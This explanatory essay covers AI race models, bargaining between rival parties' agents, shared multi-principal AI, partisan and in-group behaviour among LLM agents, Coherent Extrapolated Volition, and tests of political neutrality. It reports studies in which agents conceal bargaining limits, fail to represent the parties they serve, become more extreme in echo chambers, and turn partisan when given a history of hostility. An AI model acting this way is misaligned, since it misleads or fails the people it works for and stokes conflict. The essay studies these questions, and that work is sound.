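*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

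Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e=0$ doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with $e=1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Partisan ethics affects the race through $e$. For example, a church might value a rival church's success at less than 1 because it expects the rival's AI to spread heresy, even if it thinks that AI is perfectly safe.

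Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, they all choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. It gains the cases in which its best rival was ahead by less than $\varepsilon$, which have a probability of $\varepsilon/\mu$. In each of these, its own AI, worth $s$, replaces a rival's AI worth $s(1-e)$, so it gains $se$. But its AI is also more dangerous in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Cutting safety pays when

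$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu}>\frac{\varepsilon}{n},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad s>\frac{\mu}{ne}$$

Teams therefore keep cutting safety until $s=\min(1,\ \mu/(ne))$, the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. With $\mu=1$, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose full safety. At an enmity of 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5, so a disaster is 50% likely. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose 0.4, which makes a disaster 60% likely. The derivation covers only tiny changes in safety, but larger changes don't benefit a team in these examples either.

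The number $\mu$ describes the technology. When it is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. With $\mu=2$, two teams choose full safety even at an enmity of 1.

### Why information can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability and teams that know every team's. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with $\mu=1$.

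| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, and its lack of safety matters only if it wins, so it can cut precautions with little expected harm. This brings its score closer to those of stronger teams, which then cut their own precautions to stay ahead. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, even a team with the highest possible capability ends up with a safety level of only two thirds.

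When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader has to set its safety low enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and its AI has probability $s$ of being safe. The runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Winning is then worth about $s-\Delta$ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gives up if $s\leq\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if that is lower. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. Teams that didn't know the race was so close would have no reason to reduce safety that much.

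Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for each new model, so the other columns probably fit better. Secrecy might lower the risk in the model, but it would also make trust and agreements between teams harder. The paper also suggests merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

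The paper leaves out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Some people might feel this way about the al-Qaeda programmers in a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. The same derivation works for such teams. With $\mu=1$ and an enmity of 2, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.25, and a disaster would be 75% likely.

### Races between states

In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that compete to deploy a risky technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In every period, a state either waits to learn more or deploys a version of the technology. A more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

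Enmity again either increases the risk or has no effect. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to get it first, but Russia might.

The two models give different results for close races. When Armstrong's teams know all the capabilities, a smaller lead always means less safety. In the states' race, a laggard gives up if it is far behind or feels only moderate enmity, so the danger grows if it catches up. But a hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind may gamble on an unsafe version, which can push the leader to take more risks too. In that case the danger falls if the laggard catches up. Slowing a rival could therefore increase the danger if it leaves the rival hostile and still able to win.

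Safety research can also backfire in the states' race. If a dangerous version becomes slightly safer, a state that would have chosen a weaker version may now deploy the dangerous one. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements only reduce the risk. This level is lower when enmity is high, because hostile states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

In both models, enmity is a fixed number, though in practice it depends on what each side expects the other's AI to do. A party that thinks its rival's AI would raise taxes slightly has less reason to race than one that thinks its rival's AI would abolish property. These expectations can be wrong, and each side could correct some of the other's mistakes by publishing its own AI's instructions.

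The models also assume that a successful AI gives its builders what they wanted. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode suggests that builders can't rely on this. A team that doubts it can instil its own positions in its AI has less to gain from winning. If five teams with an enmity of 0.5 valued their own success at 0.8 instead of 1, the risk of disaster in the ignorant race would fall from 60% to 47%.

The trade-off between safety and winning is also less strict than in the models. A company whose AI causes accidents may lose customers and go out of business before it wins. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most advantageous design for a state may sometimes also be safer, but they argue that serious trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying.

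### Why rivals usually have a deal to make

Both races assume one decisive winner. If several systems operate at once, their owners have to deal with each other, and some already use agents to do this. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that negotiate bills or call businesses for a user.

Fighting costs both sides something, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this point to ask why wars happen at all. Suppose that sides A and B dispute something worth 1, that A would win a fight with probability $p$, and that fighting would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A expects $p-c_A$ from fighting and B expects $1-p-c_B$. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A a share $x$ with

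$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

If the odds are even and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than a fight. The fight could be a war, a lawsuit or an exchange of cyberattacks between two parties' agents. Fearon discusses three reasons why the sides may still fail to agree.

One is private information. Suppose A has a secret capability that raises its chance of winning to 80%, while B still thinks the odds are even. A won't accept less than 0.7 and B won't offer more than 0.6. A could tell B about its strength, but B has no reason to believe it, because a weak A would make the same claim.

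AI systems might help here, because two sides could let a neutral program examine their systems and report only the odds. But a side that discloses too much gets a worse deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for a user. Its simulated opponents change their concessions by fixed rules when an agent reveals a limit or weakness, so the benchmark can measure how much each disclosure worsens the user's deal. In Fearon's example, an agent that reveals that its side would settle for 0.4 will probably not get 0.5. Parties therefore have a reason to train their agents to conceal such limits, which brings the original problem back.

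In commercial bargaining, private information seems to delay agreements more than it prevents them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information negotiated supply contracts in which neither side had a principle to defend. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time but needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. After the cost of delay, they kept 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% in theory.

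Another reason is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the odds are even today, but A will have a 90% chance of winning next year. B can expect 0.4 from fighting now. If B waits, A can expect 0.8 from fighting next year, so A has no reason to leave B more than 0.2. A would promise B half, but nothing would make A keep the promise once it is stronger. Rapid progress in AI makes such shifts in power more likely. For the same reason, the side that is behind in a race may not trust the leader's promise to share.

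In principle, a program's commitments can be more credible than a politician's, because the other side can inspect the program's code. But a language model's weights are much harder to read than code, and its operator can change the system prompt after signing an agreement, so the agent's commitments are only as reliable as the operator's.

The last reason is that the sides may treat the disputed thing as indivisible. Fearon thought this was rarely a full explanation, since the sides could add a payment, take turns or draw lots. Even if A considers any partial share worthless, it would still prefer a fair lottery worth 0.5 to a fight worth 0.4.

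A sacred cause can rule out these solutions. People who regard a site as holy, or taxation as theft, may take an offer of money as an insult. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which material offers backfired for this reason. A cause can also distort beliefs about the odds of winning. If each side believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning, each demands a share of at least 0.6, and the demands add up to more than there is to share.

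An AI can search through thousands of possible deals, which helps when negotiators have overlooked a good one. It doesn't help if its owner has trained it to reject every compromise. A party might benefit from such training, because an opponent who knows that the agent will never accept less than 60% of what is in dispute may concede that much. If both parties train their agents this way, they can't agree, because no split gives each of them 60%.

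Experiments show that agents' instructions and settings affect whether they agree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%), and pairs of fairness-oriented agents generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive ones. Conflict escalated in every failed trial but in only 2.7% of successful ones. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek agents never reached agreement under some conditions, excluding runs with technical errors.

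Agents on a shared platform have an advantage over states because the platform's operator can enforce rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that if the agents of wealthy users keep taking scarce appointment slots, the operator could cap how many each may take. This works only if both sides trust the operator.

### One system for two principals

Opposed groups could share one AI system instead of building two rival ones. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examines what such a system should do when the people it serves disagree about facts as well as values.

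In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects $0.9\times 30=27$, so both prefer this arrangement before they see the cake.

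A robot that always gives Alice's and Bob's interests the same fixed weights can't produce this result. Critch and Russell prove that a system must shift the weights if no other policy is to be better for one principal without being worse for another. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to what the system has observed:

$$\text{weight}_j\ \propto\ w_j\cdot P_j(\text{observations})$$

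If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores $0.9\times 30=27$ and an even split scores 20, so the system gives her the whole cake, in effect settling a bet between them.

Two parties could bet on tax policy in the same way. One might predict that a higher top rate will drive investment abroad, and the other that it won't. An AI system they shared would then give more weight to whichever party was right. Both might accept this because each expects to be right. Critch and Russell hope that such arrangements will make sharing a system more attractive than an arms race.

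But the arrangement looks attractive only because at least one side is wrong. If red and green are in fact equally likely, Alice and Bob each get 15 on average, less than from an even split. The shifts in weight can also be extreme. If two parties make opposite predictions three times, each with 90% confidence, and one party is right every time, its weight becomes 729 times the other's. The losing party would then have a strong reason to abandon the system, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their result depends on the principals keeping to the agreement after the bets are settled. They also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and leave the system alone once it is running.

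If two churches expect the same observations and disagree only about what is right, the system has no differing predictions to compare, so the weights never change. The churches still have to agree on the starting weights.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight for years?

Wikipedia's bots, simple programs that volunteers write to make routine edits, have worked side by side for over two decades. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted how often bots undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times, compared with about three for human editors. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The researchers concluded that even harmless bots could end up in long, unintended conflicts.

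In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis but also looked at what the edits did. They found that the great majority were routine and often cooperative. For example, when editors rename an article, bots redirect its old titles to the new one. If editors rename it again, another bot may overwrite the earlier bot's redirect. A program that only counts undone edits can misclassify this as a fight, although both bots are keeping the links correct.

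Geiger and Halfaker's explanation is more convincing because they examined the purpose of the edits. They found some real conflicts, where bots followed incompatible rules, but these were rare. Wikipedia is also a poor model for rival causes because its bots serve one project with common rules, and administrators can block a bot that misbehaves.

### Agents from opposed parties

Researchers have begun to pair language-model agents that hold opposed political positions. In most of these experiments, the agents' positions move closer together.

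In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (2026), agents playing Republicans and Democrats rated their warmth towards both parties from 0 to 100 and then talked to each other. Warmth towards the opposing party rose in every condition, although the paper also reports slight polarisation among the Republican agents. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a debate on climate change between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, all running on Llama 3.2. The Republican gradually moved towards the neutral agent's position, while the other two hardly moved. The Republican may have shifted because of the model's own political lean or because the scientific evidence was against its position.

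Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in more detail in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* They surveyed each agent's views on one of nine topics, including taxes, then paired the agents for conversation. A judge model rated their final agreement from 1 to 5. With Gemma 3, average agreement was 3.76 for agents with identical views and 1.90 for those furthest apart, so opposed agents mostly disagreed. But telling both agents to take a strong stance raised agreement between the most opposed pairs by 0.20, when it should have reduced agreement. Among these pairs, those that had described themselves as least open to persuasion agreed most. The nine models tested had at most 12 billion weights, so larger ones may keep to their roles better.

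*The Social Laboratory* (2025) found an even stronger tendency to agree. In 362 debates between small Llama agents that were not told to seek consensus, the average convergence score was 0.88, where higher means more similar. However, the score measures similarity of meaning rather than agreement, so two opposite statements about the same tax could score high if they use many of the same words and ideas.

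A party would not welcome this drift, because an agent that gives way to the other side doesn't represent the party. Agreement can also favour dominant parties. Van Mulders and colleagues cite a test on 2,225 European Parliament records in which models without party instructions tended to side with those parties. Most of the experiments with opposed agents relied on prompts, and preference training on a party's own material might produce agents that give way less often.

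Drift also depends on which other agents an agent talks to. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) found that agents could move towards extreme positions when they discussed a topic in an echo chamber. If a movement's agents talk mostly to each other, they may therefore become more extreme without further training.

Abdurahman and colleagues tried to produce open hostility between two groups of agents. They divided 25 agents between the groups in a virtual town and ran the simulation for three days. Depending on the condition, agents repeatedly received messages that the other group threatened their safety and resources, their values and traditions, both or neither. The researchers chose Mistral models because ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility.

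Threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts about twice as much as threats to values (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). When agents perceived both, the threat to values added almost nothing. Hostility peaked early and then declined, even though the program kept repeating the threats. Friendly contact between the groups, which nobody had programmed, was followed by fewer hostile acts.

This suggests that reassuring a rival about its safety may do more to prevent conflict than discussing values. But the agents' groups were arbitrary, and telling an agent in a sentence that someone threatens its traditions is a weak substitute for a real creed. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of a sacred cause.

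Agents don't always attack when they can. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents competed for jobs that gave them the energy to survive, and could spend a little of that energy to make a job worthless to others. Only one agent did so, four times across all runs.

### Taking sides without instructions

Opposed camps might also form without anyone assigning them. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how this could happen. An agent moves towards the opinions of speakers it trusts and away from the opinions of speakers it distrusts. Agreement increases trust, and disagreement reduces it. In simulations of 100 agents, these rules can produce two hostile camps even when the agents have no group labels.

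The researchers then gave each agent one of two labels and made some agents biased. A biased agent overestimates how much it agrees with speakers who share its label and underestimates how much it agrees with the others. The camps may or may not divide along label lines, depending on how strong the bias is and what share of agents have it. If the bias is very strong, agents trust those with their own label regardless of their opinions.

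To check the rules, Caticha and colleagues measured how a language model changed its opinions and trust after new messages. Its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust in 86% of 712. These tests support the rules for single steps, but don't show that a large population of language models would split into the camps seen in the simulations.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided populations of eight language model agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and gave them no instruction to favour their own group. The agents shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave the member of its own group minus the points it gave the member of the other.

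When an agent could keep points for itself, group names alone usually produced about 2 points of favouritism. For most models, the ten rounds of history added 3.5 to 8 more points. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, went from 2.25 to 10, giving every point to its own group. Agents also favoured strangers who shared their label.

To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. When the invented history showed each group favouring itself, the agents usually did the same. When it showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism almost disappeared, and when it showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent did too. The agents seem to copy the behaviour they have seen, so two populations that start out fair may well stay fair. The stronger models also gave more to a generous member of the other group than to a stingy member of their own.

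Attacks by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism. Agents running on GPT-4o favoured their own group more after the other group had excluded, blamed and robbed it for five rounds, while those running on GPT-5.1 favoured theirs less.

Chen's groups had no beliefs to defend, and the results depended partly on the task's wording. Rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 Mini but not in the nine stronger models.

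Tests of the newest models can easily miss the risk. When GPT-6 Astra's history came from real play, it divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Every copy had started by sharing equally, so the histories contained only fair behaviour. After an invented history in which the groups favoured themselves, Astra's favouritism rose to 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 also shared evenly at first, but the same invented history raised its favouritism to only 0.8 points. A party could therefore make some models that share evenly partisan without changing their weights, by giving them a record of past hostility.

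## Can an AI system be built that no side has reason to fight over?

Rival groups would have less reason to race if one AI system were acceptable to all of them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to describe a goal for such a system. He assumed the AI would be powerful enough to shape humanity's future, and one of his aims was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over its starting instructions. Chatbot developers aim more modestly for answers that people on opposing sides accept as fair.

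### What would people want if they knew more?

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky's AI would apply this idea to all of humanity by predicting what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In the name "coherent extrapolated volition", "extrapolated" refers to this prediction, and "coherent" means that the AI would act only where the predicted wishes agree.

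Better knowledge could settle some political disputes. Two voters who disagree about a tax only because they expect different effects on investment would agree once both knew the effects. People's wish to be better could settle other disputes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred plans to kill Steve and claims to be protecting people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred himself thinks hatred never justifies killing, so the AI would not count the plan as part of his volition.

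Yudkowsky's provisional rules weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would stop or call a programmer. The procedure is a starting point that people's predicted wishes could replace with something else, such as a constitution.

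### Advice for an enemy programmer

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers built the AI. He answered that they would probably destroy the world by accident, as careless academics would. He then imagined exceptionally careful terrorists who still have al-Qaeda's morals but can solve the technical problems, and who fear that their own mistakes will ruin the future of Islam.

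One of the terrorists imagines an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence and is just as afraid of being wrong, and asks what advice would stop him from ruining the future of Islam. The terrorists should follow the same advice, since they too may be making errors they can't see.

Another terrorist suggests telling the American to study the Qur'an and do what it says. But an atheist would not take that advice, and he might misinterpret the book if he did. The terrorists need advice the American has a reason to accept, and their best argument is that he would want them to follow it too. So they can't tell him to serve their creed, because he could tell them to serve his.

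Yudkowsky thinks the terrorists would end up with something like his own proposal. They would tell the American to trust a wiser version of himself over his present opinions. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to see the truth of Islam, as they expect people would. Yudkowsky then asks what advice he would give the terrorists, and follows it himself. For example, he refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI because he would not want the terrorists to write in their own principles.

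The argument works only for people who doubt themselves and are willing to give their enemies a say. Yudkowsky sets aside anyone who wants to own the world and any team not cautious enough to fear that it might be wrong. He asks whether the remaining teams would have anything to fight over, and answers, "I honestly don't know." He thinks they could agree not to care about the answer as long as none of them knew it.

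That agreement might not survive once they learned the AI's answer. The terrorists accept the procedure because they expect it to vindicate Islam, and an atheist might accept it because he expects the opposite. Alice and Bob liked their bet on the colour of the cake for the same reason. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares the teams to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept one that works out the mass from evidence. The account concedes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

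Yudkowsky considers letting one person, the "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He says he would want the terrorists to take precautions at this step to keep them from discovering that everyone ends up an atheist and then interfering. Peace would then depend on the losing side not knowing the outcome.

### Objections to the proposal

Yudkowsky accepts that people's values might not converge even with perfect knowledge, but he gives two reasons for hope: many disagreements rest on factual errors, and the wishes of people who hate each other tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. According to Arbital, the AI should not act on matters where people's wishes diverge. For example, it would stop a rogue AI from killing everyone but would not choose people's pizza toppings.

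If views on tax still diverged, the AI would presumably leave tax to ordinary politics. A party that mainly feared its rival's AI might accept this, but a movement that regards taxation as theft might not, because it would see the AI as allowing theft to continue.

Somebody also has to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky admits this ("The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision"), and Hanson complained about it. One reader of the Arbital account lists several rules for whose wishes should count: give every living person equal weight, weight people by their present influence, or give the dead a share too. The reader points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so that rule may not prevent conflict.

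Fearon's model supports the reader's point. If winning the race is worth 1 to a company and racing loses it 0.1, a company with a 30% chance of winning can expect 0.2 from racing. One vote among eight billion is worth far less to a company that wants to decide the future. If its owners mainly want a comfortable life, a share of a much richer world might satisfy them. The reader accepts this but adds that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those preferences still conflict.

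Arbital also considers the possibility that a majority are "selfish bastards" who, even with full knowledge, would allow people to own artificial minds as slaves. As a safeguard, the AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors alone and let them veto the result. But this veto could give rival groups a reason to fight over who counts as a contributor.

Zealots might reject the thought experiment altogether, because someone who is certain that scripture already contains the answer has no need to ask what an infidel should do. Yudkowsky replies that if a creed is true, better-informed people will come to believe it. This would not reassure a believer who thinks that human reason is corrupt and needs revelation to correct it.

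Hateful factions are dangerous even if they are included in the negotiations. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of combining people's wishes, in which negotiators assume that a random person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If talks fail, everyone else can expect $0.99\times 1-0.01\times 100=-0.01$, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all of the world's resources in return for doing no harm, and the others would have to accept. A procedure meant to remove the motive for conflict would then reward the people who most want to hurt others.

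Nobody can compute humanity's volition, and Arbital describes the proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at a very powerful AI. The al-Qaeda argument is still useful for testing simpler rules, because anyone who proposes one can ask whether they would accept it from an opponent.

### Equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejects the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a chatbot to have no effect on how people vote, but the chatbot might do this by hiding good arguments or lying. Stray also thinks presenting only true facts is not enough, because a writer can mislead by choosing which ones to include.

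He proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach together. The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, whose test is whether the main participants in a dispute would agree that an article presents their views accurately.

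Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition more precise. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of an answer $y$. An answer belongs to the set $P$ if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is then

$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in P}\,|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|$$

Suppose 40% of each side approves when a chatbot refuses to discuss a tax, while 75% of the left and 72% of the right approve when it sets out both cases. Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but both like the other answer better, so the refusal is not in $P$. The rule can still waste approval, because it would choose an answer with 50% approval on each side over one with 49% on the left and 90% on the right.

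To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 disputed issues in the United States and took ten questions on each from Reddit, ranging from neutral to angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

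Every issue had an answer that both sides rated highly. The balanced answers met the definition most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People approved of answers that took their own side more than of balanced ones, but by less than 10% on average. A company may therefore lose little by offering partisans a balanced chatbot. But approving of a paragraph is much less demanding than trusting a system with power. The participants were also all Americans from an online panel.

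Each of the 1,600 answers got only about 19 ratings from both sides together, so a single answer's high score could be partly luck. Combining the ten questions on an issue gives about 186 ratings for each kind of answer, which makes the comparison between balanced and one-sided answers more reliable.

### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that any response to a political question takes some position. A moderate answer is a political position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even valuing tolerance favours some views over others. Training data and raters also have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

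They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table applies each to a question about whether to raise a tax.

| Approach | What happens with the tax question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user may miss useful information |
| Avoidance | The model explains the present tax but not whether to raise it | Stating the present rate may look like an endorsement |
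| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as biased | The answer can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same treatment | The shared answer may be biased |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's politics | Users see fewer opposing views |
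| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Other companies offer models with different politics | Users get contradictory answers and possibly more misinformation |

Some of these approaches contradict each other. A model that mirrors each user can't also treat all users alike, so two developers could both claim to be neutral while their models behave in opposite ways.

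Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible among people who already share values such as tolerance. This limits the practical importance of the claim that neutrality is impossible. For example, two parties that accept elections may agree that a summary of a tax debate is fair, even if a revolutionary rejects the summary.

### How developers test their own models

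OpenAI published its test in October 2025. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions pushed the models furthest from neutrality. Even OpenAI's reference answers didn't score zero. The test excludes web search, so it can't detect a political lean that comes from a model's sources, which may be where Grok's came from.

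Under Anthropic's standard, Claude should keep its political opinions to itself unless a user asks for them, and should make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Fortune (2025) reports that the company rewrote Claude's system prompt to include such guidelines. Anthropic also trains Claude by rewarding traits that fit this standard, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative.

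Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay supporting a Democratic health policy and another supporting a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported, and separately checked for opposing arguments and refusals.

| Model | Even-handedness |
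|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not entirely equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the scores. When GPT-5 graded the same responses, it agreed with Claude in 92% of cases, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't replace a check against human judgement.

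The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score may therefore depend partly on how a grader treats evasive answers.

An even-handedness score also doesn't show which side is treated worse. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a judge that compares paired topics and records the size and direction of any bias. A developer would need both to correct the bias.

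Anthropic has tested each new model for political bias since February 2025, and a later model's safety report still included a section on even-handedness. Anthropic's even-handedness standard applies to its own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

Independent researchers have found more bias than these scores might suggest. In a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models (reported in Harrison, 2025). Prompting could make many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral answers. In a later test by Stray and colleagues, the usual answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from liberals on average. Grok's did not, though its lean varied by issue.

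These findings are consistent with Anthropic's results, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when a user asks an open question. The users in Anthropic's essay tasks have already chosen a side, so tests of open questions, such as Stray and colleagues' or the Washington Post's, are more relevant to undecided voters.

Stray and colleagues criticise companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, and for relying on a single liberal-conservative scale. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions. But Stray and colleagues are right that neither company's published scores come from people on both sides of each issue.

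### Neutrality by government order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about these judgements by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or test results.

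The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

There is a good case for such a rule. People can't choose which system a public office uses, and many political philosophers think a state should not promote one view of the good life. The order restricts only what the government buys, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. It also cites a real error, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures.

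The main objection is that the order equates bias with one side's doctrines. Its example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", and the other ideas it lists, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, also belong mostly to the left. It names no right-wing doctrine. Some of the listed ideas include factual claims researchers can test, so a vendor might make a model avoid accurate statements to protect a contract.

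The order also fails the test from the al-Qaeda argument. The people who wrote it would probably not accept the same rule from a Democratic president who listed only conservative doctrines. Both parties could more easily accept a version that named no doctrines, or one that required similar approval from people on both sides. Agencies would still have to follow it, and Branch argued that they failed to follow the existing order with Grok.

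### Public input, partisan choice and disclosure

A developer could ask a representative sample of the public how its model should answer, so that a few employees or an owner don't decide for everyone. OpenAI takes a small step in this direction. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, but the company still makes the decisions.

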